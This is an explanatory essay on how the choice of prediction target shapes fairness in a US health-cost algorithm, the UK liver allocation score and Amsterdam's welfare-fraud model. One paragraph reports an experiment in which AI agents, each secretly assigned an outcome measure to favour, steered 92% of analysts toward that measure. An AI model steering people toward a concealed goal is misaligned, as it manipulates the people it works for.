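The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Spending was a defensible target to use in place of need, because sicker people generally cost more, insurance claims record spending in detail, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Predicting cost was also the industry's usual practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

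### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The researchers compared the scores with patients' later medical costs and with their later health, which they measured from diagnoses, laboratory tests and blood pressure readings.

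| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was fair by the standard that Northpointe's defenders used for COMPAS, because a given score meant roughly the same cost for both races. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar scores. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had 26.3% more chronic conditions. Their hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia were also worse. The difference in blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates, judging from earlier medical studies.

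Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Comparing average costs would have hidden this gap, because Black patients cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) but also had more active conditions (1.9 against 1.2).

Even with insurance, poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Discrimination by doctors and patients' mistrust of them could also reduce spending. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. Black patients also had lower costs than white patients for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

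An invented example shows how such differences lead to unequal scores. Suppose a year's treatment for each chronic condition costs $5,000 for a white patient, and barriers to care reduce this to $4,000 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five then each have bills of $20,000. The algorithm can learn this pattern without data on race, because its inputs include the previous year's bills and procedures, and it correctly predicts $20,000 for both patients. If the threshold is also $20,000, white patients qualify with four conditions but Black patients need five, because the prediction for a Black patient with four is only $16,000.

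If spending per condition in a group is k, a predicted cost of s corresponds to s / k conditions. Patients in the group with the lower k must therefore be sicker to reach the same score. Predicting cost more accurately would not fix this, because spending per condition really does differ between the groups.

### Changing the target

To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They compared white patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until patients of both races near that cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but it does not predict whom a better algorithm would select, because the simulation used each patient's later health, which no algorithm could know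 in advance.

In a more practical test, the researchers trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of selected patients |
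|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients' share of total spending fell by about a quarter, but their share of avoidable spending barely changed. Care management reduces costs mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care. Even a hospital that only wanted to save money would therefore probably do better to predict avoidable cost than total cost.

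The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

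This repair needed no fairness constraint and no separate thresholds for Black and white patients. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, checked whether it made anything else worse. They selected 3% of the same hospital's patients by predicted illness and repeated this on seven random splits of the data. The average number of chronic conditions rose from 6.5 to 7.6 among selected Black patients and from 5.1 to 7.4 among selected white patients, so the new algorithm found sicker people of both races. The researchers' statistical test supported a 64% cut in the racial gap with no loss of accuracy for either group.

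That result depends on defining accuracy as finding sick patients. When Auerbach and colleagues defined it as finding expensive patients, they could not establish that fairness could improve without a loss of accuracy. The difference could decide a legal case, because US discrimination law sometimes lets an organisation defend a policy that disadvantages one race by showing that the policy is necessary for a legitimate aim. A hospital's defence of the old score would be weak if its stated aim was to manage illness, but stronger if its stated aim was to manage spending.

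Some developers have only cost data to train on. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that these developers can sometimes predict need better by using fewer inputs. If two patients have the same recorded illnesses, the one with much higher bills last year will probably cost more next year too, but need not be sicker. If, among patients who are alike on the other inputs, higher past bills go with higher future cost but equal or lower future need, then including the bills improves predictions of cost and worsens predictions of need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved this for models in which the extra input has a linear effect.

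They then tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital's data. One model predicted cost from 150 inputs, and a second used 128 of them, leaving out demographics and past costs. The smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the following year, whatever the number of places in the programme. It also selected more Black patients.

A developer with several possible targets may be able to compare them before collecting much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a method that identified the least biased of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions from a sample of 1,024 patients. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) instead aims to predict cost more accurately and equitably across patient groups, especially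 for people with high needs. Such predictions are useful for budgeting, but a hospital that used them to choose whom to help would still pass over ill people who receive little care.

### From scores to care

The 84% reduction was measured in scores in a dataset, and the study did not follow patients under a corrected score. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to build a better predictor with the manufacturer for a future version of the product. Changing the scores might have a limited effect on enrolment, because doctors made the decision for most patients whom the algorithm flagged.

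Doctors did little to correct the old score. Only 1.3% of observations in the sample were of patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% of whom were Black. Choosing the same number of patients at random from each band of scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%. Those patients would also have accounted for 7.6% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.3% for those who actually enrolled.

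Enrolment is also only a means to better health. The researchers tested the score against patients' later health, so they had to check whether the programme itself had changed that health. Their checks ruled out a large effect within the year. Correcting the score might therefore do little for a patient's blood pressure or blood sugar in that time. The programme could still prevent emergencies or help over a longer period, and the researchers note that care management is widely considered effective. But the study shows only whether patients were selected fairly, not how much they benefit from the programme.

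### Illness, avoidable harm or benefit

The three targets also reflect different ideas of need. Counting chronic conditions favours people who are already ill. It gives hypertension the same weight as heart failure, which is one reason the researchers wanted to develop a measure with several dimensions. Predicting avoidable cost favours people who are likely to have a crisis. It selected more Black patients than predicting total cost did, plausibly because Black patients averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year, compared with 0.19 for white patients. All three targets cover the following year, and the choice of period can matter as much as the choice of outcome, as liver allocation in the UK shows.

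None of the targets measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. A very sick patient may have conditions that extra appointments can't improve, while regular calls from a nurse might keep a less sick one out of hospital. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested the assumption that people at the highest risk benefit most. They used five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. The job-training trial showed no such pattern.

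Sharma and Wilder then compared selecting people by predicted risk with selecting them by predicted benefit. With the information the trials had collected, selecting by benefit was clearly better only for school classes. They also simulated much better predictions by letting the model use people's actual outcomes. Selecting by benefit was then better in all five trials, even when they gave people at the 75th percentile of risk twice the weight of people at the 25th. Nobody knows these outcomes in advance, so the simulation supports collecting better data on who benefits, but it doesn't show that a hospital with ordinary records should stop selecting by illness. As with the US jobseekers, there is also a moral case for putting the worst off first.

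A developer who trains a model to predict future illness also faces the child-welfare hotline's problem, because patients whom the programme helped look low-risk in the records. When Zhang and Coston gave AI models a healthcare version of the task without hinting at the problem, 40% of the newer models' answers mentioned it but did not correct it in the code. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which analysts worked with an AI agent. The experimenters randomly assigned each agent an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the analysts chose the measure assigned to their agent.

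### Diagnoses as a proxy

Predicting illness instead of cost replaces one proxy with another, because a hospital knows about illness mainly through its own diagnoses. If doctors miss more disease in Black patients, the count of chronic conditions also understates their needs. The laboratory results in the Obermeyer study are some evidence that Black patients really were sicker, although doctors usually decide who gets tested.

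The UK Biobank, a large medical research project, avoids that difficulty because it took blood from every participant at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared those blood tests with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of those with results in the diabetic range, 19% had no diabetes diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. A single result doesn't establish a disease, and a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis.

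They then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a test. They trained some on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood test results, giving both the same information about each person. When each model could select 10% of people, those trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes-range blood sugar, 23% fewer of reduced kidney function and 29% fewer of anaemia than those trained on blood test results. Finding one case of anaemia took 15 tests with the model trained on diagnoses and 11 with the model trained on blood test results.

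This supports the wider point about targets, with a different proxy and in another country, but it does not replicate the American finding on cost and race. The manufacturer's national analysis comes closest to replicating that finding, and it is somewhat credible because the company had little to gain from confirming the problem. The studies by Auerbach and colleagues and by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues both use data from the original hospital.

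The British results on ethnicity are mixed. Doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white than in white participants, even after Jeong and colleagues allowed for severity, so one cannot assume that records always understate illness in minority groups. For diabetes, training the model on blood tests raised the share of undiagnosed non-white cases it found from 32% to 89%. This meant selecting 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, and only about 3% of those selected had a result in the diabetes range.

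A poor target can also mislead a developer who is comparing finished models. Jeong and colleagues ranked four anaemia models trained on different targets. The model that best predicted who would be diagnosed within five years was the worst at identifying who had blood test results in the anaemic range at the start. A developer who checked the models only against later medical records would have chosen that model.

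## Liver allocation in the UK: life-years counted over five years

Since March 2018, an algorithm has decided which adult in the UK gets the first offer of most livers donated after brain death. It ranks patients by how much longer each could expect to live with that liver than without a transplant. This target is much closer to what doctors and patients care about than the US hospital's forecast of cost. But the algorithm counts survival only up to five years, and for a young adult most of the gain from a transplant comes after that.

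NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, had 781 people on its liver transplant waiting list at the end of March 2025. It calls the 2018 arrangement the National Liver Offering Scheme and the number used to rank patients the Transplant Benefit Score. It told hospital staff that, under the old rules, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient.

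### From a goal to a score

NHS Blood and Transplant stated its goal before anyone built a model. According to its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working unit set up in November 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient joins the list. The unit could choose to allocate livers by need (how soon a patient would die without a transplant), utility (how long the patient would live with one) or benefit (utility minus need). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the most life-years in a simulation. The unit recommended allocation by benefit in November 2014.

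The score governs only part of the system. A liver donated after brain death goes first to super-urgent patients and then to a few other priority groups, including children with a liver cancer called hepatoblastoma. If surgeons can split the liver, children and very small adults have first claim on the left part, even when an adult needs the whole organ. The score then ranks adults and larger children with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. One time in ten, chosen at random, the liver goes instead to a separate list, ranked by waiting time, for patients with "variant syndromes" such as intractable itching, for which the usual measure of severity works poorly. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped carry roughly twice the risk of graft failure. They are outside the scheme, and the local centre chooses who gets them.

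Commentators describe the score in different ways, and the official policy doesn't help, since it speaks of "expected survival" without giving a time limit. The limit appears in a methods paper for the committee that oversees the scheme, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). Two sets of statistical models, built on past patients' records, each draw a survival curve. Write S0(t) for the probability that a patient is still alive after t years without a transplant, and S1(t) for the same probability with the liver on offer. The score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, with both cut off at five years:

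score = ∫₀⁵ S1(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S0(t) dt.

The area under a survival curve up to a cut-off is the average time a patient lives within that period, which statisticians call restricted mean survival time. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (Prosepe, van Geloven and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of a transplant in the same way. The essay *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues) instead describes the quantity as a patient's likelihood of surviving five years. These are different measures. A patient who will die in four months and one who will die in four years both have no chance of surviving five years, but the score treats the first as far needier.

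### What the limit does to a ranking

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors know exactly how long two patients will live.

| | Patient aged 62 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 0.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Survival with this liver | 12 years | 35 years |
| Gain counted over five years | 5 − 0.7 = 4.3 years | 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 12 − 0.7 = 11.3 years | 35 − 2.4 = 32.6 years |

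The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain nearly three times as many years. The cap counts only five years of survival with a transplant for each of them, so they differ only in how long they would live without one. Ranking by benefit is therefore the same as ranking by need for any two patients who would live more than five years after surgery. Narayanan and colleagues put the average predicted survival after a transplant at about 4.5 of the possible five years for most patient groups, so differences in utility can have little effect on the order.

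There can still be a case for treating the older patient first. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, but the alternative is often a later transplant. Suppose another suitable liver arrives in a year and would work equally well for the younger patient. Giving the first liver to the patient of 62 then yields 12 + 1 + 35 = 48 years between them. Giving it to the patient of 30 yields 35.7, because the older patient dies before the second liver arrives. If no second liver comes, the totals are 14.4 and 35.7 years. On these numbers, treating the older patient first gives more years overall if the younger one's chance of a second liver is above about 63%. This argument fails for a young patient whom the ranking repeatedly passes over.

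Real patients also differ less than the invented pair. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared US patients who had a transplant with others who did not. The average gain was 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. These averages also have a cut-off, but it must be later than twelve years, since the youngest transplant group averaged 12.6. Over that longer period, people aged 50 to 69 gained no more than those aged 30 to 49. The youngest adults gained less than either group, partly because they lived longest without a transplant. The study did not assign transplants at random, so some of these differences may reflect whom doctors chose to operate on.

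Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group's formal comment from 2015, three years before the scheme began, which warned that the cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group added that more expected years of life are lost when a younger person dies, and that a long wait is especially damaging to a career or the chance of having a family. The developers had chosen five years because they had no data for a longer period. Narayanan and colleagues note that the developers' 2024 paper lists the cap among the score's limitations but doesn't mention its effect on younger patients.

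### Scores by age

In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), Attia, Webb and colleagues measured how strongly the score favours older people. They used the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease assessed by the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to join the list, which requires at least 49 points on UKELD, the UK's measure of the severity of liver disease. The researchers added representative synthetic data and calculated what the algorithm would predict for each person.

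| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The score is effectively a number of days out of 1,826. The older group's score was nearly twice as high as the younger group's, although the two groups were equally ill by UKELD and by the measures used in the United States and in Eurotransplant, an organ-sharing network of European countries. Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups, while predicted survival after a transplant differs by 26 days.

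Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer even when they were too well to qualify for the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease, to reach such a score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. Attia and colleagues' results support the somewhat weaker claim that younger patients often have to become much sicker first. Their modelling study used one unit's patients, so it shows how the formula ranks people but not how many died because of it. In 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than patients over 60.

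The score puts a 65-year-old so far ahead of an equally ill 35-year-old only because the cap excludes the younger patient's later years and the model predicts that the older patient will die much sooner without a transplant. The cap is a fault in the target, but the prediction may be correct, since age can make the same liver disease more dangerous. Attia and colleagues report that after 2018, as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, death rates on the waiting list evened out across ages, which suggests that older people had previously been at greater risk. But they warn that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions, and neither the US nor the Eurotransplant system gives priority by age.

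The data are weakest on what happens to people who never get a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant built its first waiting-list model from 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and few of them were still waiting after two years. Centres had mostly chosen the sickest patients for surgery, so a model that drops patients from the data on the day of their transplant will be too optimistic about survival without one. The child-welfare hotline has the same problem, because the agency's interventions hide what would have happened without them. The statisticians compensated by giving extra weight to untreated patients who resembled those who had received livers. This helps for the first two years, but it can't make up for the shortage of data on the other three of the five years the score counts.

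### Cancer patients and the 2022 revision

Weak data had a more visible effect on people with liver cancer. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the algorithm predicted a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant means a lower score, and in the first three years the score rarely directed a liver to a cancer patient. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), a letter to The Lancet by Attia, Ian Rowe and others, drew wider attention to the problem.

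The designers had fitted separate models to the two groups, with complete records for 3,859 people without cancer and 660 with it. Each model starts from a baseline survival curve and shifts it up or down according to the patient's characteristics. The position of that curve depends heavily on which year's registrations serve as the baseline. The original score used 2006 for people without cancer and 2009 for people with it, and it treated everyone who registered after 2012 as if they had registered in the baseline year. The resulting anomaly can be detected only by running the same patient through both models.

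The scheme's monitors had already noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers. In November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which advises NHS Blood and Transplant on allocation, agreed to look into it. A new working unit used larger datasets of 8,393 registrations and 6,261 transplants. It changed the baseline to the most recent group of patients and decided to drop inputs that did not improve the predictions. Because real data ran out after about two years, it also replaced the waiting-list curves with estimates drawn from other registries and clinical knowledge. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* results paper acknowledges that the update at first produced "some unexpected results".

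The unit ran 14 simulations of liver allocation to the people on the waiting list in 2018–19. It compared them on deaths and removals from the list, total life-years and how often a cancer patient ranked first. The last measure is a distributional goal, which the unit chose openly after clinicians complained. It set no equivalent test for age, and the five-year cap stayed. The revised score took effect in October 2022, nearly three years after the group agreed to investigate.

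Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score against its critics in a letter to The Lancet, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, arguing that any adjustment harms one patient to help another. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Prasad and colleagues also argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify a low priority for some of them, but not a formula in which cancer itself lengthens predicted survival. In US records from 2010 to 2019, cancer patients had shorter average survival without a transplant than other patients. According to the same comment, Qu and Schmelzle objected in another letter that MELD, the American severity score that the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer.

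### Deaths on the waiting list

The strongest evidence for the scheme concerns the first half of its goal. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated allocation by need, utility and benefit on patients whose data had not been used to build the models. Allocation by benefit gave the best results for deaths and life-years. They also report that mortality on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival from the day of joining the list rose and survival after a transplant did not worsen. One co-author, Alex Gimson, chaired the working unit on allocation, so the developers were assessing their own work, though they used a national registry that records every transplant.

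The before-and-after comparison can't show how much the score contributed, because in March 2018 the UK also began offering most of these livers nationally instead of region by region. That change by itself would help very sick patients in areas with few donors. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that it explains the improvement together with better prediction of need.

The later figures are less impressive. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list in the years before the scheme. The share has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. These results make it harder to credit the score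 with a lasting fall in deaths, but the worse ones don't show that it stopped working, because the pandemic disrupted several of these years and some centres closed altogether at times.

In the ninety months covered by the review, 2,389 livers went to patients selected using the score, not counting a suspension in spring 2020. That was a little over a third of the 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors that UK centres carried out in that time. The other livers were allocated through the urgent and paediatric tiers, the variant list, local choice by doctors, or a fast-track process for livers that earlier patients' surgeons had declined.

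### Whether prediction brought in utilitarian ethics

Narayanan and colleagues argue more generally that predictive logic "bakes in a utilitarian worldview", which aims for the greatest total benefit, because life-years are easy to calculate and other moral considerations are not. No committee wants to decide how many points to deduct for a history of drinking. A formula that leaves such questions out looks neutral, so officials can agree on it without the debate an explicit moral choice would provoke.

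The record does not fit that description very well. The working unit received a maximising goal in 2013, before it had an algorithm, and compared that goal with allocation by need. NHS Blood and Transplant discussed the principles with patient groups at annual meetings. Prediction can serve either principle, since the old system also relied on it. That system used UKELD, which estimates the risk of death using blood tests, to put the sickest first, which is not a utilitarian rule. The current scheme also does not maximise life-years throughout. Children's first claim on split livers and the one-in-ten draw for variant syndromes both constrain the score, and NHS Blood and Transplant set the odds of the draw to match that group's share of new registrations.

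The score is also a poor example of utilitarianism. A utilitarian would count the thirty-fifth year of life after a transplant as well as the fifth, but the algorithm ignores everything after five years. As a result, it mostly favours whoever would die soonest without a transplant, which is closer to the rule it replaced. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it optimises life-years badly. The complaint from younger patients in 2015 was partly that the system was not utilitarian enough.

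A narrower version of their argument holds. The committee chose its principle deliberately, but the available data determined how the principle worked in practice. The algorithm counts survival because hospitals record deaths, but it leaves out symptoms such as constant itching or exhaustion because hospitals have no standard record of how patients feel while waiting. It counts benefit only within five years because that was how much follow-up data existed. It is hard to find anyone in the published record who defended the five-year limit on moral grounds.

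The choice also raises the question of who was entitled to make it. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*, each transplant centre and a representative for children have one vote each in the Liver Advisory Group. Patients have no vote, although by late 2025 the organisation had recruited patient partners and required their attendance for a meeting to be valid. Narayanan and colleagues want a wider public debate about the moral framework and point to US kidney allocation, which went through a decade of public participation.

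Such a debate would not necessarily lead people to reject prediction. Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, surveyed 172 UK adults online. Most wanted allocation to take account of whether a patient was likely to take their medication (79%) and to drink less in future (77%). Only 21% would count a patient's likely contribution to society, a consideration the patient group had raised on behalf of the young in 2015. The participants in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* thought that urgency, life-years gained, age and quality of life should all matter. These samples are small, and agreeing on how to weight the factors is much harder than approving them.

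### The 2025 review

Concerns from patients and staff led NHS Blood and Transplant to review the whole scheme. The British Liver Trust, a charity, told patients that the review would decide whether to keep or change the scheme, and that NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers would receive the recommendations.

Seven patient organisations sent a joint response in April 2025, published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties. The groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the list. They asked for outside experts to check the calculation and for it to be published in a form that patients could follow. They also wanted the review to reconsider the weight given to age and, now that longer records existed, to count more of the life-years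 beyond the cap. Their other main demand was for quality of life to affect who gets the next liver. One patient, who received a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, described having been too ill to work or do much beyond sleeping on the sofa.

The review committee presented draft recommendations to patients in September 2025. Judging by PSC Support's *NLOS* response later that month, the draft proposed replacing the benefit calculation with a score based on need. The score would go beyond UKELD to include other clinical factors and measures of quality of life. Age would no longer enter as an "unadjusted" variable. Patients with cancer or a variant syndrome would be ranked with everyone else, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses. The committee also recommended an appeals process, to start immediately, and a public tool for calculating a patient's score. Sarah Meredith,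 a 31-year-old patient whose case the Financial Times reported in 2023, had learned of the algorithm by accident and found that she could not appeal her score and her doctors could not override it. She discovered how the algorithm treated younger patients through a web app that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built with his team to calculate the score.

Moving to a score based on need would be a fairly small change, because the cap had already made the benefit score largely a measure of need. How the new score treats age matters more. If it ignored age entirely, the two patients in the invented example would rank equally whenever their test results matched. That would end the disadvantage younger patients now face, but it would not give them the credit for the decades ahead that patient groups argue for. It could also lead to more deaths among older patients, if they really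 do die sooner at the same severity. Narayanan and colleagues would rather keep age in the model and either gather better data or constrain the age distribution of recipients, though they concede that dropping age is easier to defend to the public.

The committee found no validated way to measure quality of life in this setting. Health economists often multiply the years a treatment adds by the patient's quality of life afterwards, which can lower disabled people's ranking. The patient groups asked for poor quality of life to have the opposite effect, so that someone suffering badly on the waiting list would move up it.

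Until a new system had proved fair, PSC Support wanted local doctors to keep deciding who received livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Doctors had used these livers, despite their higher risk, to help patients whom the score left waiting. The charity was also troubled that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

The allocation policy that came into force in October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 16 facts about the recipient, including age. In his bulletin for December 2025 and January 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director for transplantation announced that the review was complete and would move to implementation (Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*). According to an NHS Blood and Transplant paper for the Liver Advisory Group from the same period, statisticians were still helping to "evaluate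 and implement any required changes". One of the two people leading that work is Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter on cancer patients, the critics' reply to the score's defenders (Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*) and the 2024 study on age.

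## Amsterdam's welfare check: one definition of fairness, tested in use

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to decide which benefit applications its investigators should look into. The city chose its definition of fairness before using the algorithm, whereas in the US courts the argument over definitions began after judges were already using the scores. Amsterdam tested the model against its definition, corrected the model when it failed and then tried it on live applications. The trial went badly, and the city gave up the project.

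The city had good reason to be careful. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, partly because of an algorithm that built risk profiles. Most of these parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

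The city's documents set three aims for Smart Check. Investigators should investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those investigated, the model should not be biased against vulnerable groups, and it should do better than human caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city was more interested in keeping people out of debt than in catching as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Officials projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

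### The model and its label

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and passes it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or turn up at the applicant's home, and the investigation may delay payment. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

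Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one member of the enforcement staff would check whether a flagged application really deserved an investigation, a second would carry out the investigation, and an employee of another department would make the final decision. If the process worked as described, some wrong flags would lead only to a second reading of the applicant's file.

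The model was an explainable boosting machine, an algorithm whose score is a sum of separate contributions, so staff can see how much each feature raised or lowered it. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as features such as postal codes that might stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

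The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that staff had applied this label subjectively. The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned which applications city employees had considered worth investigating. If those employees had been quicker to suspect people without Dutch nationality, the model could learn the same bias, and testing it against the same kind of label might not reveal the problem.

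The past investigations were also unusual cases. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to score ordinary applications too high.

### Four measures of one model

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its results for different groups of applicants. The figures for the city's first version were as follows:

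| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures. The model flagged them more often, wrongly flagged a larger share of the whole group, and, among applicants who had done nothing wrong, was much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags on them were mistaken. A reviewer who checked only whether flags were less reliable for non-Dutch applicants could therefore have approved the model.

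The last two rows can be used to calculate the base rates, meaning the share of each group that needed investigating. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share that did not need it, 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others, so the base rates are 47% and 60%. With base rates this far apart and a model this inaccurate, the measures cannot all be equal at once, for the reason Chouldechova derived for the court scores. Both base rates are also far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so the table probably exaggerates how many people the model would flag in an ordinary month.

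The city chose to equalise the false positive share after considering how needless investigations affect people on low incomes. It wanted every group to bear the same part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it believed that this measure reflects how efficient the predictions are and captures little of the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

This choice is defensible, but it protects groups more than individuals. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch figure of 13.70%, a faultless non-Dutch applicant would still have faced a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a faultless Dutch applicant. Only 40% of non-Dutch applicants in these data were faultless, so the wrong flags would have fallen on a smaller proportion of the group. Equalising the false positive rate would have removed that difference.

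The false positive share does have a practical advantage, because the city can calculate it knowing only how many people are in a group and which flags were wrong. The false positive rate also requires knowing which unflagged people were faultless. Smart Check's testers had no full investigations of those people and relied on caseworkers' view that the applications looked fine.

### Correcting the model by reweighting

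In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications it had received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

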